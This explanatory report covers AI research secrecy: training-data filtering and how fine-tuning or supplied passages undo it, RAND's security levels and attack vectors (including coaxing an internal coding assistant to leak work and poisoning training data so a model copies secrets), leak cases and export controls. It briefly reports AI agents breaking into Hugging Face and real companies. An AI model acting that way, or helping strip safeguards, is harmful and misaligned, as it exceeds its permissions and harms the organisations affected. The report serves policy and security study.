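Developers can also leave dangerous text out of a model's training data, so that removing an open-weight model's safeguards isn't enough to get the information. This is easier to test than withholding a paper, because researchers can train two otherwise identical models, one with the text and one without it, and then try to teach the second model the missing information.

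In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. They removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtered models did no better than chance on one of two tests of related biology, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably suffer. The models also resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the removed material, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand.

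When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well. An additional safeguard prevented this, but none of the defenses they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. An AI agent that can search the web may therefore find information its developer removed from the training data, a limit that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also points out.

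Undoing a data filter takes little computing power. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker who already had suitable text could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. They also trained protein models with viral sequences removed from the data. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only about a third as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but almost as much on other proteins. However, about $80 of fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored even the largest model's performance at predicting viral sequences. An attacker may not need the exact data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), a model trained on the genomes of related viruses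 learned to predict the genome of an excluded species in less than an hour on one chip.

The main obstacle is therefore getting the data. The test questions and text that O'Brien and colleagues used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to prepare, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but sensibly withheld the text they had filtered out, which an attacker could have used to reverse their work. Removing information from a model adds much less protection when that information is in a public database, as many protein sequences are.

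Better methods are making attacks harder. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to learn dangerous knowledge, so they used medicine as a stand-in. Their largest filtered model was only as good with medical text as an unfiltered one trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the computing power.

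In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by repeatedly training the model to get worse at medical text while it learned everything else. At about a billion parameters, undoing this took 20 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing document filtering alone. But that was only about 2 million tokens, or 1.5 million words, and medical papers are easy to find. (The token counts in this study and *Deep Ignorance* aren't comparable because the two studies measure recovery differently.) It is also unclear how well such results apply to hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill. That may be why Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its new hacking ability after Moonshot removed the security material.

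### What divides openness from restraint

People who favour openness point out that nobody knows in advance who the defenders will be. A reviewer can warn a few large companies but will miss others who could have found a fix, such as students. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) notes that cryptographers share their systems so that as many people as possible can look for weaknesses, and warns that many flaws in AI systems may go unnoticed without similar transparency.

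Safety research needs the details too. Glarou and Jaggi took their medical test case and much of their evaluation method from Rathi and Radford, and had a more resistant technique ten months later. If Rathi and Radford had published only a summary, outsiders would have struggled to check or improve on their result. Secrecy could also give a few wealthy laboratories and countries disproportionate control over AI, a concern Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) raised in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*.

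The case for restraint is that publication is permanent and attackers can be quicker than defenders. A foreign intelligence service may rediscover whatever a company withholds, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power. Keeping a working tool from them is worthwhile even if it doesn't stop a state. Disclosing a danger also does little to protect people who can do little about it. Maiwald and colleagues warn that, without better safeguards, open-weight models may keep spreading the dual-use abilities of frontier models within months of the frontier models' release.

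Whittlestone and Ovadya attributed much of the disagreement over withholding research to differing beliefs about the risks of publishing and of restricting, whether restriction works, and how soon more dangerous systems will arrive. Events have largely settled the question of timing. In 2019 a researcher could reasonably think harmful AI was too distant to justify new review procedures, but by 2026 models had broken into real companies.

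How much restriction helps depends mainly on whether defenders can prepare before attackers rediscover the result. A delay of a few weeks is often enough for a software flaw. Two students matched GPT-2 in six months, and nobody had a general remedy for convincing fake text by then. When a remedy takes longer than rediscovery, a delay only postpones the harm, though even that can be useful if people spend the time changing how they verify a caller or a document.

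The danger that withholding research will concentrate power depends on who is denied access. Whittlestone and Ovadya think well-established institutions could reduce this danger by making publication decisions legitimate. An outside researcher loses much less if they can apply for a withheld dataset, and appeal if the company refuses, than if they don't know the dataset exists.

Companies could provide better evidence by recording, for each paper they delay, when someone else published the same result, whether criminals were using it by then, and what defenders had done with the extra time. A few years of such records from several companies would be more useful for setting the length of a delay than further debate about GPT-2.

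## Can an AI company keep its research ideas secret?

A company that decides not to publish a training method still has to stop it from leaking through its own staff, computers and offices. It can probably keep the method secret for months, and perhaps for a few years if very few people know all of it. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues described what keeping such a secret would require against each class of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states.

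Ideas are harder to keep secret than model weights because researchers need to read, discuss and change one another's methods. A thief can copy the code for a training recipe, photograph a document that describes it or get a researcher to talk about it. A defence against one of these does little to stop the others.

Some ideas are also visible in the finished product. Once a company releases a model that reasons in writing before it answers, competitors know that such a model is possible and can start working out how to build one. Secrecy works better for training techniques that competitors can't detect in the released model.

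The estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months gives a rough idea of what secret methods are worth. If a company's methods are 16 months ahead of a rival's, the company is two halvings ahead:

2^(16/8) = 2² = 4.

The rival needs four times as much computing power to match the company's models. If the company spends $500 million on computing for a training run, the rival would have to spend $2 billion or get the company's methods. The same lead would give a larger advantage today if progress has sped up since 2023, the last year the estimate covers. The estimate also combines many improvements, so a thief who steals only one would gain much less.

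### Forty-four ways to steal an idea

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, in the same nine categories that RAND used for model weights.

| Category | Attacks | An example for research ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Infecting a researcher's out-of-date laptop |
| Misusing credentials | 3 | Using a password that someone left in shared code |
| Breaking the access control system | 2 | Stealing a secret key that the login system relies on |
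| Bypassing the access control system | 2 | Finding a forgotten copy in a chat log or draft paper |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Getting an internal coding assistant to reveal another team's work |
| Recruiting, coercing or deceiving people | 7 | Drawing out a researcher at a conference dinner |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 9 | Listening to a meeting through hacked conference equipment |
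| Physical entry and access | 9 | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Attacks through suppliers | 4 | Setting up a fake research partnership |

Of the 44 attacks, 38 come from RAND's study of model weights. The six new ones are learning secrets from former employees, steering a friendly conversation towards them, watching or listening from outside the building, hiding recording devices inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later copies secrets to a less protected place. Most of these attacks work because an idea can be so small. One photograph of a whiteboard might capture a training method, but it could not capture terabytes of weights.

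To find out which attacks were realistic, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held eight interviews and consulted 20 experts, half at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half in writing. The experts rated whether each class of attacker could carry out each attack and whether defences could prevent it. RAND converted the ratings to a five-point scale and used gaps between attackers' abilities and the defences to adjust its security levels.

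This is informed opinion, mostly from security specialists. Only one participant was an expert in AI research and only one in AI safety, so the group was better placed to judge how attacks work than how much the defences would disrupt a laboratory. The study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers compartmentalisation instead, so readers can't check how closely the experts agreed about any one attack.

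The experts rated attacks that exploit people and careless procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An amateur with $1,000 can't train a spy and get them hired, but might overhear two researchers on a train or talk to someone who has just left the company. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

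Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which testers tried to see sensitive information at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes. An AI laboratory may be more careful than these ordinary companies, but its researchers also work in cafés, at conferences and at home.

### Fewer people, fewer leaks

Compartmentalisation reduces the number of people who can leak a whole idea. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that everyone who knows it has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in any year. If 200 people know it, the chance of at least one leak within a year is

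1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If only 20 people know the idea, the chance of a leak is about 18%. Over the 16 months of the earlier example, the chance is 93% for the larger group and 24% for the group of 20. Keeping the group small therefore gives the company a good chance of preserving its lead for as long as the lead is likely to matter, but over five years even the group of 20 would have a 63% chance of a leak.

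People who leave take the idea with them, so if five of the 20 leave each year and the company replaces them, 40 people will know it after four years. The assumption of independence is also too simple, because a hacker who gets into a shared document can learn the secret without help from anyone who knows it. A company therefore has to limit how many copies of the idea exist as well as how many people know it.

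### Five insight security levels

RAND's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five tiers of attacker as its security levels for model weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and adds to the protection that the weights should already have.

| Level | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Non-disclosure agreements that cover research ideas; software that detects attacks on staff computers; test models kept off the open internet |
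| ISL2 | Sensitive results shared only with teams that need them; encrypted, centrally managed devices; formal exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Compartments with codewords and lists of authorised people; company devices only; background checks; monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people needed to open the most sensitive material; approval for foreign travel; altered copies that show who leaked them |
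| ISL5 | Nobody in more than one of the top compartments; isolated buildings; no remote work; government clearance or an equivalent check |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with Dr Chen, a fictional researcher who chooses training data. She needs to know how well another team's secret training recipe works with different mixtures of data. At a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop.

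At ISL2, Chen's workday would be much like one at any careful technology company. She can work from home on an encrypted laptop, and the company can erase her phone remotely if she loses it. When she needs to know about the recipe, she asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader for a summary, but only the leader's judgement keeps them from sending the whole recipe.

At ISL3, Chen can't use her own laptop or phone for this research. Her work computer blocks USB sticks and limits screenshots, and software monitors her activity for changes from her usual behaviour. She knows the other team's project by a codeword, and someone authorised to work on it writes her a summary that leaves out the techniques. The company's monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material before. When Chen leaves her desk, she locks her notes away, and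 a security officer may check that she has.

Under ISL5, Chen would leave her phone at the entrance to a shielded building and work on a computer with no connection to the outside world. She wouldn't know who works on the recipe, so she would send her question through an administrator who isn't allowed to see the technical details. Two researchers would write the answer, a security officer would review it, and two people would carry it to her on a storage device. An answer that once took a single chat message might take days. ISL5 would also change her life outside work. She couldn't finish her work at home or discuss it over dinner, and the company might refuse to let her attend a conference. RAND even lists on-site housing as a possible measure.

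The experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, which cost little and may already be in place at many AI companies. At the upper levels, experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were essential to protect against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted these measures were worth the money. RAND leaves companies to decide which ideas deserve such protection. A company could reasonably choose ISL5 for one training method and ISL2 for everything else.

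### The engineer who took Google's files

The best-documented theft used a simple method. Prosecutors said Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded files to his personal Google Cloud account. He joined the company in May 2019 and began stealing files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, according to prosecutors quoted in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that he took more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023.

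The files described the chips, other hardware and software that Google uses to train large AI models. They were mostly about how to build and run an AI supercomputer, so the case is only partly about algorithmic insights in RAND's sense. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files.

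In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the trade secret convictions. On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

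Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That should worry other companies, since Ding still copied files for almost a year at Google, which has far more security staff than most firms. ISL3 is meant to stop employees like him and includes systems that look for large or unusual transfers of sensitive files. Those systems would not have helped if he had remembered an idea and described it to his next employer.

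Prosecution also comes too late to recover a secret, and a sentence of less than a year may not deter someone who expects to make a fortune from stealing one. But US law does give companies another reason to control access, because it protects a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

### What AI companies have restricted

OpenAI began dividing up its research before RAND published its security levels. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the company used a system called "tenting", in which only people admitted to a project could know about it. While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, staff had to check that colleagues within earshot were in the same tent before discussing it. The company also kept some technology on isolated computers, required fingerprint scans to enter some rooms, and allowed only approved internet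 connections.

One person told the newspaper that OpenAI at first gave staff either all the information about a project or none, and later became more selective. The tents resemble the compartments in RAND's ISL3, and ISL4 includes fingerprint locks and isolated computers. Having a few of these measures doesn't put OpenAI at either level, because an attacker needs only one unprotected route.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company limited how many people knew about its most valuable efficiency methods. Google DeepMind delays strategic papers for six months. Both accounts come from the companies or their staff, and neither shows how often secrets still get out.

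### Whom to trust with a secret

Compartments work only if the people inside them can be trusted, so RAND adds background checks at ISL3. At ISL4, staff with the most sensitive access must also report relationships that could be used to pressure them. At ISL5, the company admits only people with government clearance or an equivalent check. RAND's example is a rule that would exclude foreign nationals, which would be a serious loss for a field that recruits worldwide. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard relies on private vetting partly for this reason.

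Screening for spies produces many false alarms because spies are rare. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, two of whom are spies, and its checks catch 90% of spies but wrongly flag 5% of everyone else. The company would probably catch both spies, but would also flag about 100 innocent people. If investigators treat foreign birth or family abroad as a warning sign, most of the people they suspect will be loyal immigrants, some of whom may leave for a competitor and take their knowledge with them.

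Checks at hiring would also miss people who become a risk later. According to prosecutors, Ding had worked at Google for three years before he began taking files. Monitoring access to sensitive files therefore seems more useful than a longer questionnaire for applicants. Extending this to employees' messages and private relationships is much more intrusive. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues listed vetting for sensitive AI work as a priority but did not rank it in their top ten.

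Outsiders can't easily judge whether a company vets people well. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI developers tell regulators how they vet staff, how many people have each level of access and what security violations have occurred. It recommends keeping this information confidential, because publishing details of the defences could help a malicious employee get around them.

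### What secrecy costs research

No study has measured how much compartmentalisation slows an AI company, so the best evidence comes from other fields. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), the economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 US patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The orders also held up the patents, and officials lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. Gross compared heavily affected firms and technologies with less affected ones.

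The orders appear to have kept the inventions out of public view. They also made the inventions harder to commercialise and reduced later work that built on them. The affected firms moved their patenting away from the restricted fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, long after most of the secrecy had ended.

The finding about later work carries over best to AI, because researchers can't improve on a method they have never seen, whether a government or a company is hiding it. The firms' move into other fields is less relevant, because they lost the chance to patent and sell their inventions, while an AI company can use a secret method to improve its products. Gross measured secrecy between firms, and separating teams within a company may have larger or smaller effects.

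In 2001 and 2002, new US laws introduced background checks and stricter control of laboratories and samples for research on dangerous pathogens. Dias and colleagues (2010), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the change, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover, as a control.

The numbers of papers and authors grew, and more organisations worked together. But authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen with the control, and each paper took roughly two to five times as much funding.

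The rules probably caused only part of this increase. Funding grew rapidly after the anthrax attacks of 2001, and new money often pays for buildings and long projects before it produces papers. The checks and locked laboratories resemble parts of ISL3, but the biologists could still discuss their ideas and publish most of their results. Dias and colleagues therefore measured the cost of controlling people and materials, and an AI company that also restricted conversation would face a further cost.

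A company can still roughly compare the slowdown from compartmentalisation with the advantage it protects. Suppose compartmentalisation slows its research by a quarter. In 16 months it would make only 12 months of progress, and at the eight-month halving rate it would need about 1.4 times as much computing power to make up the missing four months. This might be worthwhile to keep a fourfold advantage, but not if the rival would discover the same methods within a few months anyway.

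### Safety staff need to see the whole

RAND wants fewer people to know everything important about how a company builds its models, but safety researchers may need that knowledge. A dangerous behaviour can result from a combination of training data, a reward used later in training, and the tools the finished model can use. If three teams each know about only one of these, each may think its part is harmless.

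Summaries like the ones Chen receives would not solve this problem. Unlike Chen, a safety researcher looking for an unexpected fault may not know what to ask. The team that built the method would also choose what its reviewers could see. Even without strict compartments, important warnings can fail to reach the right people, as happened at OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

One answer is to give a small safety team access to every compartment. In the earlier illustration, adding ten safety researchers to the 20 people who know an idea would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 18% to 26%. That extra risk seems worth accepting to check a model that could cause serious harm. However, the ten would know more secrets than almost anyone else in the company, so they would be obvious targets for spies. ISL5 would not allow the arrangement for the top compartments, because nobody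 could work in more than one.

A company could have its safety team read sensitive material only in a secure room, with a record of each visit, and let it question any research team directly. The company would also need a way for staff to report a concern to someone who can see the other compartments. RAND includes whistleblower protection from ISL2 upwards, but mainly for reports about security.

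Compartments can also weaken outside reviews. The employee-level access that Anthropic gave METR in October 2026 lets evaluators see a great deal if most employees can see most of the research. At a company that had reached ISL3, an ordinary employee's account would open only a few compartments, so evaluators would have to negotiate access to each of the others.

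## What do export controls on AI cover, and how do they reach researchers?

Export law can make a researcher's access to a training method depend on their citizenship, whereas a company that compartmentalises its research grants access according to what their work needs. Export law rarely restricts AI researchers in this way now, because US controls on AI apply mainly to chips and don't cover published papers or open weights. But the US government already has the legal means to control unpublished methods, and in October 2026 China proposed to restrict some of its own.

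### From item to licence

The US Export Administration Regulations cover most civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use something, including blueprints and spoken advice. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations.

An exporter first looks for the item on BIS's control list, where each entry has a five-character code. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, in which 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment. Software entries have a D in place of the A, and technology entries have an E. Computers containing advanced AI chips come under 4A090. Items that the regulations cover but the list doesn't describe are labelled EAR99, and most exports of them need no licence.

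The exporter next has to check the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China. The exporter also has to check who will use the item and for what. Even an ordinary item may need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations that it considers a security risk, or wants the item for a weapons programme.

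If the exporter needs a licence and no exception applies, BIS and other departments review the application. A "presumption of denial" means they will almost certainly refuse, while "case-by-case review" means the application has a real chance of approval. Anyone who wilfully exports without a required licence risks up to 20 years in prison.

### When a conversation counts as an export

A deemed export to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which BIS determines by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. A deemed export can happen through a document, a conversation or something seen on a screen. US citizens, green-card holders and people with refugee status or asylum don't count as foreign persons, so the rules may apply differently to two colleagues born in the same city.

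Employers already deal with this rule when they sponsor a foreign specialist for an H-1B work visa, because they have to certify whether they need an export licence to share their technology with that person. They usually don't need one for AI researchers, since most training code and methods are not on the control list. BIS also excluded deemed exports from the licence requirement it created for AI chips in 2022, although older controls on chip technology can still apply.

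The regulations also exclude technology and software that anyone can obtain and freely pass on, for instance from a library, an open conference or a public website. Encryption software is an exception with its own conditions. They also exclude the results of fundamental research, which is research whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and which the researchers haven't agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons.

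The fundamental research exemption dates back to the Cold War. In the early 1980s, US officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from American universities and conferences. A National Academies panel concluded in 1982 that universities were responsible for very little of the loss, and that the country would gain more security from fast, open research than from restricting it. President Reagan adopted much of this reasoning in September 1985, when he signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government should classify the work.

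NSDD-189 covered federally funded research, but BIS's exemption applies regardless of who funds the research. The exemption covers the results of the research but not controlled material used in it. For example, if a chipmaker lends a university a controlled design, the professor can't show it to every foreign student just because the results will be published.

Some kinds of publication review can remove the exemption. Researchers keep it if a sponsor only wants to check a draft for its own confidential data, or to delay it briefly for a patent application. They probably lose it if they agree that a company may withhold their results for commercial or security reasons, though the results qualify again once the restriction ends. A company that withholds dangerous research, as a careful publication reviewer might recommend, therefore brings more of its work under export law. Google DeepMind's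 six-month wait for strategic papers would have the same effect on work done in the United States.

### US controls since 2022

The current controls began on October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips, computers containing them, and chipmaking equipment to China. BIS revised the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

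In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies and limits on how much computing power most other countries could buy. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary written for exporters, describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying places that met security conditions. Companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15.

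The Diffusion Rule would also have been the first to put model weights on the control list. Its new entry, 4E091, covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It left out open-weight models because published material is outside the regulations.

After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But it left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. During that time, exporters could not be sure which parts still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

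The controls have loosened in some places as well as tightened. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A manufacturer can ship at most half as much of a product to those two destinations as it ships to customers in the United States. Buyers must also screen their remote users.

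Remote use was the obvious gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could rent them in a third country without the chips ever going to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, or to their foreign subsidiaries.

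"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800. The limit is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

It would take 760 H100s, running at 40% of their top speed, more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights. A limit of 760 H100s thus leaves room for ordinary research but not for training a frontier model from scratch. Newer chips are faster, so it takes fewer of them to reach the limit.

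According to Morrison Foerster, data centres count together if they are linked and can share work as a single unit. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would work poorly for training one large model but well enough for running many small experiments or answering customers' requests.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including the 4E091 entry for model weights. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so details may change.

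The rule has an unusual origin. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, though BIS has to interpret and enforce it. (The "super intelligence" of the title is ordinary AI, which an executive order has renamed.)

### Four cases

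Suppose a team at a US company posts a paper online about a new training method. The team needs no export licence, whoever reads the paper, because the method is now public. The team could also send the draft to foreign co-authors or a journal's reviewers beforehand, as long as it intended to publish the paper. But if a reader in another country asks for a detail that isn't in the paper, the answer is a separate release, and the paper's exemption doesn't cover it.

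The regulations also don't apply to open weights uploaded for anyone to download. But if a developer first sends the weights to a few vetted security firms abroad, it has exported them without publishing them, so the regulations apply. With 4E091 gone, sending them to most of these firms would need no licence. If BIS listed model weights again, however, a developer could need a licence for a staged release but not for a public one, which would discourage staged release.

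Showing unpublished training code to a foreign colleague is harder to judge. The company first checks the colleague's immigration status. A green-card holder can see the code without a licence. For someone on a work visa, whether a licence is needed depends on how BIS classifies the code and on the colleague's nationality. Ordinary training code is probably EAR99, which most foreign colleagues can see freely. If BIS listed the technique, a company that meant to keep the code secret would need a licence to show it to colleagues from the countries concerned, but a university group that planned to publish the same code without restrictions would not.

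The scope of export controls can change without a new entry on the control list. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two of Anthropic's models, and it applied to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

Suppose a US company wants to send 1,000 H100s to its data centre in Malaysia and rent them all to a Chinese developer of language models. The company can avoid the new licence for Malaysia because it is based in the United States. It still needs a licence for the remote use, because 1,000 chips come to 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit. Renting out only 500 chips would keep it under the limit, but it would still need a licence if it split the 1,000 between two linked data centres.

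Whether the company needs the remote-use licence depends on the customer as well as the number of chips. It would not need one for a French developer, or for a Chinese shopping site that used the chips only to recommend products. If it switched from the French developer to a Chinese developer, it would need a licence even though no chip had moved. A data centre that was already serving a Chinese developer above the limit when the rule came out has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

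### China's draft limits

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry published Announcement No. 48, which proposed 40 additions to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

The additions are a draft. The public could comment until November 15, and the announcement gives no date for a final version. But since October 16, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register the recipient, country, intended use and expected price with the ministry first. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it covers exports that had begun but were not complete.

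Exporters must register if they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let the company that owns it come under foreign control. In *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (2026), Rong links the revision to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy Manus for at least $2 billion, but Chinese officials blocked the sale in April 2026.

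The draft has different rules for models, for agents and for uses of AI in hacking. Rong gives the thresholds.

| Technology | Proposed rule | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Licence | Core technology of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with at least 2 trillion parameters, or among the world's ten most capable |
| Large models trained on China's "core data" | Ban | Models that provide services after such training |
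| Agents | Licence | For example, coordinating at least 60 agents at once, or using at least 200 outside tools, with set levels of accuracy |
| High-performance agents for sensitive work | Ban | Those mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Finding software flaws with AI | Licence | AI-assisted vulnerability discovery |
| Malicious code | Ban | AI-driven generation and mutation of such code |

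A model needs to meet only one of the tests for large models. Science and Technology Daily reported in *Chinese Open Model Reaches a New Size* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which puts it above the parameter threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but qualifies because it ranks in the top ten. Neither faces a practical limit, because their developers have already published the weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has over 2 trillion parameters, but Rong points out that it can't use the exemption for published weights because it is closed.

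The ranking test is more adaptable than a fixed number of operations, which will cover a growing number of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. But a developer can't know in advance whether its model will rank tenth or eleventh, and the rank may depend on who compiles the list.

Material that is already public falls outside the draft, as it does under US law. But a Chinese developer releasing a restricted model for the first time would need a licence, while a US developer can publish new weights without permission. The ministry says it would grant this licence automatically, almost as soon as the developer applied (Xie and Huang, 2026, *Commerce Ministry Explains Its Revision of the Export Catalogue*). Joint research that uses foreign resources would also qualify for automatic licences.

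Xie and Huang also report that installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers would count as exporting it, but selling access through an app or a programming interface would not. This distinction is close to the one between holding a model's weights and using the model. It is more lenient than the US order of June 2026, which treated the use of a hosted model as an export.

So far the registration duty does not seem to have stopped open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered, then released models and licensed them abroad, according to a state broadcaster's account quoted in IT Home's *DeepSeek and MiniMax Have Completed Registration* (2026). Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, People's Daily reported in *Chinese Models Lead the Global Open-Source Ecosystem* (2026). Both accounts come from official or party media, which would be unlikely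 to dwell on a release that officials had delayed. The ministry says the duty is partly meant to help it learn what companies want to export, China Central Television reported in *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions* (2026). It could later use that information to enforce a stricter catalogue.

### What a licence would do to a mixed team

Export controls would harm research most if deemed-export licences were extended to AI methods. Frontier companies don't publish their employees' nationalities, so the best figures are indirect. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. Of those working at US institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The National Foundation for American Policy found in 2023 that immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of 43 leading US AI companies.

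A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, and many of these researchers have since become citizens or permanent residents. Suppose half of the Chinese-educated researchers have done so and the rest are Chinese nationals on visas. Then 19% of the workforce would need a licence to see a method that BIS had restricted for China. In a team of ten people picked at random, the chance of having at least one such colleague is

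1 − 0.81¹⁰ ≈ 88%.

In a team of ten where two people need a licence to receive a restricted method, 16 of the 45 possible pairs consist of one of the two and a colleague who needs no licence. More than a third of the team's one-to-one conversations could therefore become unlicensed exports if somebody mentioned the method. Even if one of the two invented the method, a colleague who improved it would need a licence to tell them how.

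The company could apply for licences, move the two to other work, or split the project so that they never see the method. US officials normally have 90 days to decide an application or refer a disagreement to the president, not counting time spent waiting for more information. At the eight-month halving rate, three months of algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed by about 23%, so the project could have advanced by the time the two returned. A licence can last for several years, but it covers only the technology described in the application, so a team that changes its methods every few weeks would have trouble staying within it.

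Permanent residence would solve the problem for an individual, but Chinese and Indian nationals often wait years for a green card. Some would take a job elsewhere rather than be shut out of their own team's meetings for that long.

There is still a security case for the deemed export rule. Without it, a company barred from emailing a controlled design to Shanghai could legally teach it to a visitor in California, who could take it home. A foreign government can also put pressure on its citizens abroad through relatives who live there. But nationality is a crude test of risk. An American employee with gambling debts may be vulnerable to bribery but needs no licence, and a licence does not prevent anyone from copying a file.

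The rule works best for technology that changes slowly and that few people need to see, such as the design of a chipmaking machine, but most AI training methods change quickly and many people need to see them. If the US government decided to control some of these methods, it could limit the damage by naming a few specific techniques and letting existing team members continue while it reviewed their licences. A general entry for "frontier training methods" would cover what almost every large AI team in the country discusses every day.

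## What happened when cryptography and hacking research were controlled?

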